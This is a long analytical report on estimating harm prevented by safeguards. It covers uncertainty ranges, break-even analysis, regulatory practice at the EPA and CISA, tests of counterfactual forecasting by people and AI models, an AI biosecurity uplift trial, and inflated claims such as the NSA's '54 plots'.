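Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions and limited data. One type is conventional certitude, a prediction that people generally accept as true although it may not be. Another is media overreach, which is premature or exaggerated public reporting. The estimate that European lockdowns and other measures averted 3.1 million deaths arguably became an example of both once people repeated it without its caveat. Manski attributes such certitude to an impatient public that rewards simple analyses with unequivocal recommendations. A finance director who wants one number for a slide puts similar pressure on an analyst.

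Single numbers also make disagreements harder to resolve. Suppose one consultant tells the board that the approval step prevents $2.3 million of harm a year, and another says $366,000. They could have used the same records but made different assumptions. The first may have assumed a heavier tail for losses, and the second that the company would otherwise have installed an automatic check. A board that sees only the two numbers may conclude that one consultant is incompetent. If each had reported a range and its assumptions, the board could have asked what the company would have done without the step.

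*Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) describes a similar problem in the American debate about climate change, where people on opposing sides express more certainty than the evidence supports. It argues that admitting uncertainty will not end disagreements about science or values, but should help researchers and the public communicate. This benefit is modest, and readers could stop trusting analysts who admit uncertainty.

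### How readers respond to a range

Experiments suggest that reporting uncertainty usually reduces trust only slightly. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the number was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. They all then rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

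| What people saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no statistically significant difference to trust in the number or in its source, but the verbal warning reduced both. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled the four online experiments, they found that a range slightly reduced trust in the number, by 0.15 standard deviations, but had no detectable effect on trust in the source. A verbal warning reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations.

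In the third experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding a range of 17,000 to 215,000 after the number did not significantly reduce trust in it, but replacing the number with the range did, and so did giving the uncertainty as ±99,000. Calling the figure "estimated" had no effect on trust, apparently because readers didn't notice that the word expressed uncertainty. An analyst should therefore give a central figure and a range together, rather than rely on "estimated" or a general warning.

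On the BBC website, 1,531 readers answered questions about a live article on unemployment. Readers who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" after the headline rate of 3.9% considered the figure less certain than did readers who saw only the rate, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians behind it about as much.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same in 12 countries. They told 10,519 people that about 17 per cent of those aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care, and gave some of them a range of 10 to 34 per cent. The range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source. A second study, of 2,309 people in Britain, found a similarly small effect for projections of future deaths. Projections are closer to estimates of prevented harm, because both concern something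 nobody has observed.

Not all studies agree on how ranges affect trust. Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which people expressed less trust in scientists after seeing a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range instead of a single number. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews earlier research in which 25 to 49 per cent of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 per cent saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

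None of these experiments used a range as wide as the approval step's, whose high end is almost 700 times its low end. In the unemployment example, the high end was only 13 times the low end. Another review, *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, suggests that people may prefer advice with narrow ranges. People may also fail to notice how wide a range is. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved and doubled the width of the unemployment range without significantly changing how uncertain people thought the number was. They suspect that readers without context couldn't tell whether a range was wide. An analyst with a very wide range should probably say so in words, for example by writing that the high estimate of the loss is hundreds of times the low one.

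### Objections to ranges

An organisation that cares only about its average result can decide using the mean alone, without a range. Suppose the approval step costs $500,000 a year. There is only about a 25 per cent chance that its true value exceeds that cost, but its mean value is $914,000. A company that makes many decisions of this size should keep the step, because a few large savings will more than cover the losses on the many steps that save less than they cost.

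This reasoning is correct if the company can trust the mean. But its models gave means from $366,000 to $2.3 million, so the step may or may not be worth $500,000. A board that saw only the $914,000 figure would not know that its decision depended on the choice of model.

The company also needs the full distribution to work out how much to spend on better evidence. With the other inputs at their mean values, the step pays for itself if the average loss per uncaught error is above about $57,000. There is a 72 per cent chance that the true average is below that, and if the company knew this, it would drop the step and save money. On average, knowing the true loss before making one year's decision would be worth about $261,000, compared with only about $67,000 for knowing both percentages exactly. The company should therefore study its past losses first, and shouldn't pay more than $261,000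 for the study unless the result would also help with later years.

Many organisations also care about more than the average saving. The approval step saves the most when errors are very expensive, and those are the errors a small company can least afford. Such a company could reasonably keep the step even if it cost somewhat more than it saved on average, for the same reason people buy insurance.

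Even a range as wide as $4,800 to $3.3 million can be narrow enough to act on, despite a second complaint that nobody could use it. Whether it is depends on the cost of the step. If the step cost $4,000 a year, it would almost certainly be worth keeping. If it cost $5 million, there would be only about a 3 per cent chance that it was worth the money, and the mean would be far below the cost. The range leaves the decision unclear only for costs in between. In those cases the evidence is inconclusive, and a single number would hide this.

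Comparing two mechanisms can be easier than valuing either one, because they may share the most uncertain input. Suppose the automatic check costs $50,000 a year and stops 60 per cent of the errors that the employee stops. Choosing the employee costs another $450,000 a year and prevents the remaining 40 per cent of the harm. The mean value of that 40 per cent is $366,000, and it has about a 14 per cent chance of exceeding $450,000. The company should probably choose the check, even though it does not know whether the average error costs $1,000 or $400,000.

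Critics are more convincing when they say that readers will pick whichever part of the range they like. When the EPA tightened its limit on fine-particle pollution in 2024, it announced "up to" 4,500 fewer premature deaths, "up to" $46 billion in net benefits and "as much as" $77 of health benefits per dollar spent. All three figures are the upper ends of ranges. Other readers may take the midpoint, which for the approval step's range is about $1.7 million, or 13 times the median. People's beliefs can also affect which values within a range they consider likely, as van der Bles and colleagues note, citing earlier research on climate change and gun laws.

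A single published number can still be selective, because somebody can choose between the median, the mean and other figures before publication. With a published range, readers can at least notice when somebody quotes only the top. The analyst can make misuse harder by stating the median next to the range, warning that the midpoint is not a best guess, and giving the probability that the value exceeds the cost.

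### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis avoids much of this trouble by starting from the cost, which the company knows, and working out how much harm the mechanism must prevent to cover it. The analyst picks the least certain input, leaves it unknown and solves for it. At the medians of the two percentages, the approval step prevented 6.3 errors that nothing else would have caught. To cover a cost of $500,000, the average loss per error must be at least

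$500,000 / 6.3 = about $79,000

The board can now discuss whether the company's uncaught errors really cost an average of $79,000 each. People who have dealt with such errors may be able to answer that, even if they could not have suggested a distribution for the loss. The analyst's distribution gives about a 23 per cent chance that the average loss is that high.

The number of prevented errors is also uncertain, so one threshold is not enough. Its 90 per cent range runs from 1.7 to 24:

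| Errors prevented | Average loss needed to cover the cost | Chance that the loss is that high |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | $294,000 | 7% |
| 6.3 | $79,000 | 23% |
| 24 | $21,000 | 49% |

Even with 24 errors prevented, the step is slightly more likely than not to cost more than it saves. The earlier advice to keep the step if the company trusts the mean still holds, because it was based on a small chance of very large savings. A break-even table shows how likely the step is to cover its cost, but not how large the savings might be, so a company that relied on the table alone might drop a mechanism whose main purpose is to prevent rare disasters.

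For rare disasters, the analyst can solve for the probability instead. If a safeguard costs $20 million a year and the disaster would cost $10 billion, the safeguard must reduce the yearly probability of the disaster by

$20 million / $10 billion = 0.2 percentage points

This is equivalent to preventing one disaster every 500 years. Such a threshold may be impossible to meet, though advocates can make it sound easy. If the yearly probability of a disaster without the safeguard is only 0.1 per cent, even a perfect safeguard would not be worth its cost. The analyst should therefore put the best available estimate of the baseline risk next to the threshold.

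### How governments do it

American agencies follow Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on analysing regulations. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a report from the environmental economics institute Resources for the Future, quotes the 2003 version. Under that version, agencies should estimate benefits and costs in a way that reflects "the full probability distribution of potential consequences" and, where possible, give upper and lower bounds as well as a central estimate. The EPA's guidelines also recommend a central or best estimate with a range. When an agency can't put a figure on an important benefit, the circular suggests break-even analysis, which it calls threshold analysis.

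The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, used break-even analysis for its proposed rule on reporting cyber incidents. The underlying law, CIRCIA, requires operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). A report prevents harm only if CISA can use it to warn others, and nobody can count the attacks that fail because of a warning. If such a rule cost $200 million a year and a major attack cost $1 billion (both invented figures), the rule would break even if it prevented one major attack every five years. CISA expected to finish the rule in September 2026, but it was still awaiting White House review on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

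California went further and estimated the cost of the cybercrime that its rules on automated decisions and cybersecurity audits would prevent. This required an estimate of the total cost of cybercrime and an assumption about what share of it audits prevent. The total is very uncertain, as the worldwide estimates showed, and nobody can observe the share prevented. The state could instead have used break-even analysis to calculate what share of losses the audits must prevent to cover their cost. Lawmakers would then have had no benefit estimate to compare with those for other rules, but the analysis wouldn't have depended on a guess about how well audits work.

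### The EPA stops pricing health benefits

In January 2026 the EPA took the opposite approach in a rule on nitrogen oxides from new gas turbines. Nitrogen oxides help to form ozone and fine particles, which both damage people's health. The EPA (2026) said it would stop giving a dollar value for the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles, and would report only the change in emissions until it had enough confidence in its models. It argued that its past estimates had given the public a "false sense of precision", partly because it had published point estimates "instead of just ranges". It also objected to having used one national average for the benefit of removing a ton of pollution, because the effect depends on the weather, the chemistry of the air and how many people live nearby.

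Some outsiders share part of this criticism. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026) agrees that the EPA's methods tended to exaggerate the benefits, but rejects leaving the benefits out altogether. According to the law firm Bracewell (2026), business groups have long complained that the agency justified limits on other pollutants, such as mercury and lead, mainly by the reductions in fine particles that those limits also produced.

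Resources for the Future replies that the EPA had reported uncertainty for decades. The agency's software produced ranges for the number of illnesses and deaths avoided and for their dollar value. When two major studies gave different death rates, the agency presented both results and warned readers not to average them. The institute seems right about the technical analyses, though the EPA's complaint fits the agency's 2024 press release fairly well. The institute also defends counting the benefits of reducing pollutants that a rule does not target, because people's health improves either way.

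The EPA did not apply the same caution to costs. It estimated that the turbine rule would save industry between $33.8 million and $87.0 million over eight years, with future amounts discounted at 3 per cent a year. Resources for the Future points out that this range reflects only how many turbines of one type companies might build, not uncertainty about what the turbines cost. The dollar figures therefore include a saving for industry but nothing for health. This kind of omission can mislead officials. The institute found that repealing a 2016 rule on emissions from oil and gas production looked worthwhile if officials counted only industry's savings, but made society worse off once they included the lost benefits.

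The agency probably has the legal freedom to do this. Jeff Holmstead, a former EPA official, says in WBHM's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* that no enforceable requirement dictates how the agency considers costs and benefits, but that it can't make a sophisticated comparison without trying to price both. Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026) reports that environmental groups and the oil and gas industry both challenged the rule in court in March. The change may be temporary. In May the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, told Congress that it was developing a more precise way to price health benefits, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Crafting New Way to Tally Health Benefit Costs, Zeldin Says* (2026). Outside researchers have continued to price health benefits. In November, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment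 Finding* put the harm from the extra air pollution after the repeal of standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion.

The EPA's worry about false precision is a reason to publish ranges rather than nothing. Break-even analysis would have let it consider health benefits without putting a price on them. For example, the rule loosens the limit for some large, efficient turbines. In the higher of the EPA's two cases, the turbines built in 2027 save their owners about $20.8 million over 30 years, after subtracting their higher purchase price, but emit 94 more tons of nitrogen oxides a year than the ones companies would otherwise have built. The EPA's emissions figures stop in 2032. If the extra emissions last as long as the fuel savings, and we discount both at 3 per cent a year, the extra emissions amount to about 1,840 tons. The looser limit is then worthwhile only if a ton of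 nitrogen oxides does less than about $11,000 of harm, or about $9,000 with a discount rate of 7 per cent. An official whose best estimate is $30,000 a ton should oppose the looser limit, even if the true figure could be as low as $15,000.

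## How accurate counterfactual estimates are

Almost every estimate of prevented harm depends on a judgement about what would have happened without the preventive mechanism. Nobody can check that judgement directly, but researchers can test the same kind of judgement in cases where the answer can be found. They have asked people and AI models what would have happened in simulated worlds, and what a laboratory experiment would find. The results are mixed, and the errors are often large enough to change a decision.

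### FOCUS: "what if" questions with known answers

A computer can run a simulated world many times, with and without some change, to measure the change's average effect. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, based its FOCUS research programme on this idea. Intelligence analysts often draw lessons from what would have happened if they had worked differently. The programme description, *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, notes that hardly anyone had measured the accuracy of such judgements, and that there was little evidence that the lessons were usually right.

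The news site Quartz describes the first round, which took place shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. Four teams answered questions about four simulations. One simulation was Civilization V, a strategy game about building empires, with the computer playing every side. In one game the Inca became the strongest power. The forecasters received a 57-page report on that game and had to estimate how the Inca would have done if the river around their capital had been dry from the start.

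A team of 30 superforecasters came first, with an accuracy score 0.6 standard deviations above that of a control group of students training to be intelligence analysts. Raytheon BBN, a research firm, came second, at 0.37 above the control group. It recruited members of the public, screened them with intelligence and personality tests, and led them through a fixed process that alternated between individual work and group discussion. The screening may explain part of the team's accuracy. The remaining team did about as well as the students.

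These scores are relative, so a team can easily beat the students and still be far from the truth. The hardest simulation was an epidemic on a fictional island. The teams had data from one county and had to predict what would have happened across the island if schools had closed early. The superforecasters did best. The epidemiologists who had volunteered to advise them also made predictions, which Barb Mellers, one of the researchers, called "way off". IARPA now credits FOCUS with improving analysts' ability to learn from the past, but gives no scores to support this.

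*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) compares ten ways of combining judgements from a FOCUS competition. Teams of three spent 12 hours over six days on 18 questions. Each person made a forecast, discussed disagreements with the others and then revised the forecast. The most accurate method included everyone's earlier forecasts as well as their final ones. Giving more weight to people who were accurate about factual outcomes made the combined answers slightly worse. The differences were small, but they are a reason not to assume that the people who know most about what happened are also the best judges of what would have happened.

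### AI models in simulated worlds

Ezra Karger, one of the FOCUS superforecasters and a co-author of *Reciprocal Scoring*, later helped build a similar test for AI models. The accuracy of these models already matters for estimates of AI risk, because Murray and colleagues used one in place of human experts in eight of their nine cyberattack scenarios. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 24 models in three simulators.

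Each simulated world runs to a chosen point and pauses. The AI model reads a report on the world so far and forecasts what will happen next. The researchers then replay the world 1,000 times from that point with different random numbers. If an event occurs in 15 of the replays, its true probability is about 1.5 per cent. The simulator's rules determine what everyone does, whereas Waymo's replays of a few seconds of driving required assumptions about how other drivers would have reacted.

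Lee and colleagues found that models overestimated the probability of rare events in Micropolis, an open-source version of the game SimCity that simulates cities that sometimes suffer disasters. They asked 940 questions about events with a true probability of 5 per cent or less. The true probability averaged 1.5 per cent, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5 to 30 per cent. If each event would have cost $10 million, the true expected loss was $150,000 per event, but the loss calculated from the forecasts would have been between $500,000 and $3 million. The more capable models overestimated less.

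Part of this error comes from selecting the questions by their true probability. Suppose two events look identical in the report, but one has a true probability of 1 per cent and the other 19 per cent. A model that forecasts 10 per cent for both is right on average. If we then keep only the events with a true probability of 5 per cent or less, the same model appears to overestimate tenfold. This must have happened to some extent, because the models saw only a report, while the true probabilities depended on everything in the simulator. But it doesn't explain all of the error, because eight of the 24 models did worse than a simple average of how often matching events occurred in other cities, and that average has the same disadvantage.

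Lee and colleagues also ran most of the models at their lowest reasoning setting or with a small reasoning budget. The same models might do better if they reasoned longer, so the results are a better guide to the kinds of error to expect than to what AI can do.

In FreeCiv, an open-source game modelled on Civilization, the models gave 5th and 95th percentiles for quantities later in the game. Those intervals should have contained 90 per cent of the outcomes, but they contained between 22 and 77 per cent, depending on the model. At least part of the problem was probably that the intervals were centred too low, rather than too narrow, because most of the quantities grew strongly and the models expected too little growth. At 150 turns ahead, 56 per cent of outcomes were above the models' 75th percentile, when only 25 per cent should have been.

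The same error appeared in real data. When Lee and colleagues had 28 models forecast historical measles cases in American states, 82 per cent of the outcomes 20 weeks ahead were above the forecasts' 75th percentile. An analyst who used such a model to estimate how far a growing type of AI fraud would have spread without a safeguard might therefore underestimate both the spread and the harm prevented.

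Every model did worse in FreeCiv than a forecast that added the average change seen in other games to the current value. Before reading the report on a game in FOCUS, Karger had similarly counted how often each outcome occurred in 50 practice games. An analyst with records of comparable cases should probably do the same before considering the details of the current case.

Lee and colleagues also told the models one true fact about the later course of a game and asked them to revise their forecasts. Where the fact should have changed a probability by more than five percentage points, the models revised it in the right direction 86 to 94 per cent of the time. But an estimate of prevented harm also depends on the size of the change, and the models misjudged this so badly that, across all questions of this kind, their revised forecasts were on average no better than the originals.

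The test closest to estimating prevented harm used Starsim, which simulated epidemics among 5,000 people. The models forecast new infections after day 20, both without a vaccine and with a vaccination campaign on day 21 that reached 25, 50 or 90 per cent of the population. All 23 models that answered every question about the campaign were more accurate than a baseline forecast that left it out, with an average error score of about 0.7 compared with 2.9 for the baseline.

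This test is easy to pass, since a model could do so just by recognising that vaccines reduce infections. The scores also measure each forecast separately, whereas an estimate of harm prevented is the difference between two forecasts. Suppose a model predicts 2,000 infections without the campaign and 500 with it, and the true numbers are 1,500 and 600. The model's estimate of infections prevented is 1,500, which is two-thirds higher than the true figure of 900. If both forecasts had been 400 too high, the errors would have cancelled out.

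After a real vaccination campaign, the analyst knows how many infections occurred and only needs to forecast how many would have occurred without the vaccine. Lee and colleagues compared 24 AI models on these forecasts with a standard set of epidemic equations using only information in the report. Only seven models did better than the equations. Where a well-understood mathematical model of the harm exists, an analyst should use it to check an AI model's predictions.

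Events in a simulated world may also be easier to predict than the behavior of criminals. In an earlier paper on the benchmark, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) warned that skill at forecasting a game with fixed rules and rule-based opponents may not carry over to human-like adversaries who adapt. They also asked ten people to forecast the game. The group's combined forecasts were about as accurate as giving every possible answer equal probability, but the pilot was too small to show whether people or AI models forecast better.

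### Predicting a laboratory trial

An experiment can also test forecasts of how much AI adds to a danger. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models from the summer of 2025. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters what share of each group would complete all three tasks.

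| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

The median forecasts implied that AI would more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate for both trial groups, but the gap between their two medians was almost as small as the superforecasters' and smaller than the whole sample's. A forecaster can be badly wrong about how common a harm is and less wrong about how much a mechanism changes it, or the reverse, so a good record on one doesn't guarantee accuracy on the other.

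The trial's result is uncertain too, because it rests on only about five successes in one group and four in the other. A rough 95 per cent interval for the effect of AI runs from −9 to +6 percentage points. This excludes the 15-point gain that the medians implied, but AI could still have raised the success rate by half. The result also applies only to novices using models from mid-2025, and later models may help much more. Some of the models had their biosecurity safeguards removed, so the trial suggests that those safeguards could not have prevented many successes on these tasks at the time.

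Forecasts of the final harm varied far more. For a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, the middle half of the forecasters' probabilities ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold spread. If such an outbreak killed 100,000 people, a safeguard that halved the risk would prevent 2.5 expected deaths a year at the lower probability and 500 at the higher one.

Even among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, the middle half of the risk estimates ran from 0.01 to 0.725 per cent, a 73-fold spread. An organiser can use questions with known answers to identify careless forecasters, but careful ones may still disagree widely about a catastrophe. In a follow-up survey three months later, 65 of the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's predictions, and their risk estimates then moved much closer together. The new evidence may have improved their judgement, but people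 can also converge because they don't want to stand out. No outcome yet shows whether the narrower range is more accurate.

### Theories and imagination

Experts' general theories can influence which counterfactuals they accept. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) studied how professional observers of world politics reason about history. Experts who explained events by general laws and preferred firm explanations were more likely to reject "close-call" counterfactuals, which suggest that an outcome they had already explained could easily have been very different.

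People who study AI incidents may have the same problem. An engineer who believes that determined attackers always succeed may conclude that a filter prevented nothing, whatever the details of the attack. A colleague who believes that disasters are rare because safeguards are good may refuse to consider that the attacker was incompetent. Both could give confident probabilities that mostly reflect their theories. Before asking for a probability, the organisation can ask each of them to describe what would have had to happen for their view to be wrong.

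Tetlock and Lebow found that encouraging experts to imagine particular scenarios can work, and many surprised themselves. But the more effort experts put into exploring alternatives, the greater the risk that they would give too much probability to too many of them. Suppose a security team thinks a blocked attack had a 30 per cent chance of succeeding. The team is then asked about five separate ways it could have succeeded and gives each a 15 per cent chance. If no two of these could have happened together, the total is 75 per cent, and the estimate of harm prevented has more than doubled without any new evidence.

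To guard against this, an analyst can ask for the probabilities of the harmless outcomes in the same detail and require all the probabilities to add up to 100 per cent. The team must then decide whether to raise the total for the harmful outcomes or lower the five individual figures. Analysts who build tables of "what could have happened", as Woo recommends, particularly need this check, because such tables encourage people to imagine harmful outcomes in more detail than harmless ones.

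### Why incident counts are a poor check

Counts of actual incidents partly reflect changes in how much people use AI and how many incidents they report, so they may not be a better test than imagining what would have happened.

Dividing by use is the obvious remedy, but analysts must first decide what to count as use. For AI in hospitals, Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, lists every output of a model, every clinical decision in which a doctor responds to a model's recommendation, and every patient visit during which a model is active. The choice can reverse the conclusion. With invented numbers for a hospital that introduces a safeguard:

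| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful incidents | 10 | 12 |
| Outputs of the model | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Clinical decisions | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Incidents per 10,000 outputs | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Incidents per 1,000 decisions | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The rate fell by 40 per cent or rose by 20 per cent, depending on the denominator. If the model is only producing more outputs that no doctor reads, the rate per decision is the better guide. Even that rate can't show whether AI caused the harm. Santoro says that would require a controlled comparison with care without AI.

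Before-and-after comparisons can overstate how many incidents a safeguard prevented, because organisations often introduce safeguards after an unusually bad year, and an ordinary year usually follows a bad one anyway. A firm that averages 10 incidents a year might have 18 one year, introduce a review step, and have 10 the next. Comparing the two years would give an estimate of eight prevented incidents, even if the review had prevented none.

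Self-driving cars should be the easiest case, because companies record the miles driven and many regulators require crash reports. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), Abraham, Chen and colleagues used self-driving cars to test the public AI Incident Database. They adapted methods that epidemiologists use to distinguish an outbreak from a steady background level of disease, including corrections for growing use and late reports. They then sorted the history of AI incidents into phases, such as emergence, acceleration and stabilisation. For self-driving cars, they could compare the phases inferred from the database with those in California's mandatory reports.

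The two records barely agreed, with a kappa of 0.062, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If chance alone would have made them match 30 per cent of the time, for example, this kappa would mean that they matched about 34 per cent of the time. Experts who read the same data found turning points that the statistics had missed. Abraham and colleagues conclude that such methods can structure expert judgement but can't replace it.

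If an analyst can't tell from this news-based database whether incidents are accelerating or levelling off, they can't use it to measure how many incidents a new rule prevented. Mengesha and colleagues note that sources devoted to one kind of harm tend to be more representative than news databases, but many harms have no such source.

For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had no official record to compare with. They found a single shift in March 2022, after which their measure of risk stayed above its earlier level for 43 months. If a government had banned some deepfakes halfway through that period, it would be impossible to tell from the series alone whether the line stayed flat because the ban did nothing or because it stopped a further rise.

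### Designs that would do better

The organisation introducing a mechanism can often arrange a much better comparison if it plans ahead. Random assignment is the strongest option, because on average the two groups differ only in whether they have the mechanism. Its main drawback is that it requires many cases. Suppose one payment order in 1,000 causes a loss without review, and one in 5,000 does with it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, a firm would need about 15,000 orders in each group. If the harm were 1,000 times rarer, it would need about 15 million in each group.

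Randomising individual orders can miss the deterrent effect of review. If the firm exempts a random tenth of its orders, thieves who know that most orders are reviewed may give up altogether, which protects the exempt orders too. Randomising whole branches or firms would capture more of the deterrent effect, but only if thieves can tell which ones have review, and there would be far fewer units to compare.

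Staggered introduction is easier to accept where everyone is supposed to get the mechanism eventually. Suppose a company with 12 branches adds review at three of them at the start of each quarter, beginning with the second quarter, and draws lots for the order. Meanwhile, a wave of fraud is spreading through the whole industry. With invented figures:

| Quarter | Losses per 100,000 orders, branches with review | Losses per 100,000 orders, branches still waiting |
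|---|---|---|
| 1 | (none yet) | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 30 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 25 | 50 |

Review probably halved losses at the earliest branches. Losses at one of these branches would rise from 20 to 25 over the year, but judging by the branches still waiting, they would have reached 50 without review. A manager who saw only the rise might conclude that review had failed. The company should measure losses the same way everywhere, for example from bank records, because reviewers may notice incidents that other branches miss. It should also check whether the waiting branches have started taking their own precautions, which would make review look less effective than it is.

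A regulator usually can't choose at random which firms a law covers, but it can choose a comparison group before the law takes effect. It might pick similar firms in a neighbouring state, or firms just below the size at which the law applies. It should record incidents and AI use in both groups for a year or two beforehand, to see whether the groups were already diverging. Publishing the comparison group and the measure of harm in advance stops anyone from searching later for the comparison that makes the law look best.

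None of these designs can measure the effect on a disaster that might happen once in 500 years. An experiment can still test one step toward it, as Active Site did with laboratory work. A developer could randomly assign security testers to an AI model with or without its safeguards, then compare how many in each group get into a practice network. The result would replace one expert guess in the chain of probabilities with a measurement, but experts would still have to judge how many real attackers there would be and how much damage they would do.

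## Claims of prevented harm from interested parties

The people who run a mechanism usually produce the estimate of what it prevented, because they hold the records. They also tend to gain from a high figure. An agency can use it to defend its powers, a security company to sell its services, and an AI developer to argue that its models do more good than harm. They can arrive at a high figure without lying. Suppose an estimate multiplies three uncertain inputs, and each has two defensible values, one double the other. Choosing the larger value for all three gives a result eight times as high as choosing the smaller.

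### The NSA's 54 plots

In June 2013, newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), that revealed two surveillance programmes. Under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk, including the numbers and the length of each call but not what people said. Under Section 702 of another law, it collected the emails and calls of selected foreigners abroad. Officials defended both programmes with the same figure for thwarted attacks. *Claim on "Attacks Thwarted" by NSA Spreads Despite Lack of Evidence* (2013), by the news organisation ProPublica, traced how that figure passed from speaker to speaker.

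| Source of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| NSA chart | On 54 occasions, surveillance "contributed to" the government's understanding of terrorism and "in many cases" helped it disrupt potential attacks |
| Slide at a speech by the NSA's director | "54 ATTACKS THWARTED" |
| Chairman of the House Intelligence Committee | The programmes "stopped and thwarted terrorist attacks" 54 times |
| Another congressman, answering a question about phone records | The programme interrupted "54 different terrorist plots here in the United States" |

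The chart's only claim was that surveillance had helped. In the last version, the claim was that one programme had stopped 54 plots in one country. At a Senate hearing that October, the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, agreed that not all 54 cases were plots and that only 13 had any link to the United States.

The agency gave Congress the full list in secret and publicly identified four cases, presumably among its most persuasive. One concerned a San Diego man who had sent $8,500 to a Somali militant group. Another was a plot to bomb the New York Stock Exchange, which its planners had abandoned at an early stage. The third was a planned attack on a Danish newspaper, but ProPublica concluded that a tip from British intelligence had led the authorities to the suspect. In the fourth and by far the most serious case, Najibullah Zazi was days away from bombing the New York subway in September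 2009 when the FBI began following him. Even then, the only contribution from the phone records listed in a fact sheet with examples from the NSA was a new number for one of Zazi's accomplices, whom the FBI already knew about.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, examined the classified cases. Only 12 of the 54 involved the phone records. In *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014), the board's chairman told Congress that the board had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone-records programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In one case in seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect. That suspect was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway.

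The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board judged the other programme, Section 702 surveillance, much more favourably. Its *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) counts about 30 cases in which this surveillance first alerted the government to unknown terrorists or plots, and about 20 in which it supported an existing investigation. These cases led to well over 100 arrests. The FBI learned of Zazi because the NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, and Zazi had written to the courier for advice on mixing explosives. The board judged that without this tip the subway plot might have succeeded.

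The government could sometimes have monitored the same foreigners without Section 702, under an older law that required a court order for each target. The board accepted this, but noted that applications often took weeks and that the process limited how many people the government could watch. The value of Section 702 in the Zazi case therefore depends on whether the courier would already have been under surveillance without it. The board counted cases and arrests but did not estimate how many of the plots would have killed anyone.

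Officials reported one total for both programmes, which gave the phone records programme part of the credit for what the other had achieved. An AI developer could do the same by reporting a single count of "attacks stopped" for a filter that works and a monitoring system that adds almost nothing. Credit is hard to divide fairly when safeguards overlap, but the developer can at least show which safeguards contributed to each case.

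### A security vendor's calculation

Security companies often express prevented harm as a return on money spent. HackerOne's *Making the Business Case for AI Security* gives the hypothetical example of a lender that uses an AI model to assess loan applications. A researcher finds a flaw that would let an attacker get fraudulent loans approved. HackerOne puts the full loss at $3.5 million: $2 million in fraud, $1 million in penalties, and $500,000 in damaged reputation and response costs. It gives the flaw a 15 per cent chance of exploitation within a year, so the avoided loss is $525,000. Fixing the flaw costs $65,000, including a $15,000 reward for the researcher. The return is

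($525,000 − $65,000) / $65,000 = 708%

The arithmetic is correct, and the method is better than claiming the whole $3.5 million, which would give a return of 5,285 per cent. But the avoided loss is proportional to the 15 per cent figure, which HackerOne took from the upper end of its own range for "critical" flaws.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, gives a much lower figure in *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). The report identifies 495 flaws that attackers were first known to have exploited in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4 per cent of the number published. A year earlier the ratio was 1.9 per cent.

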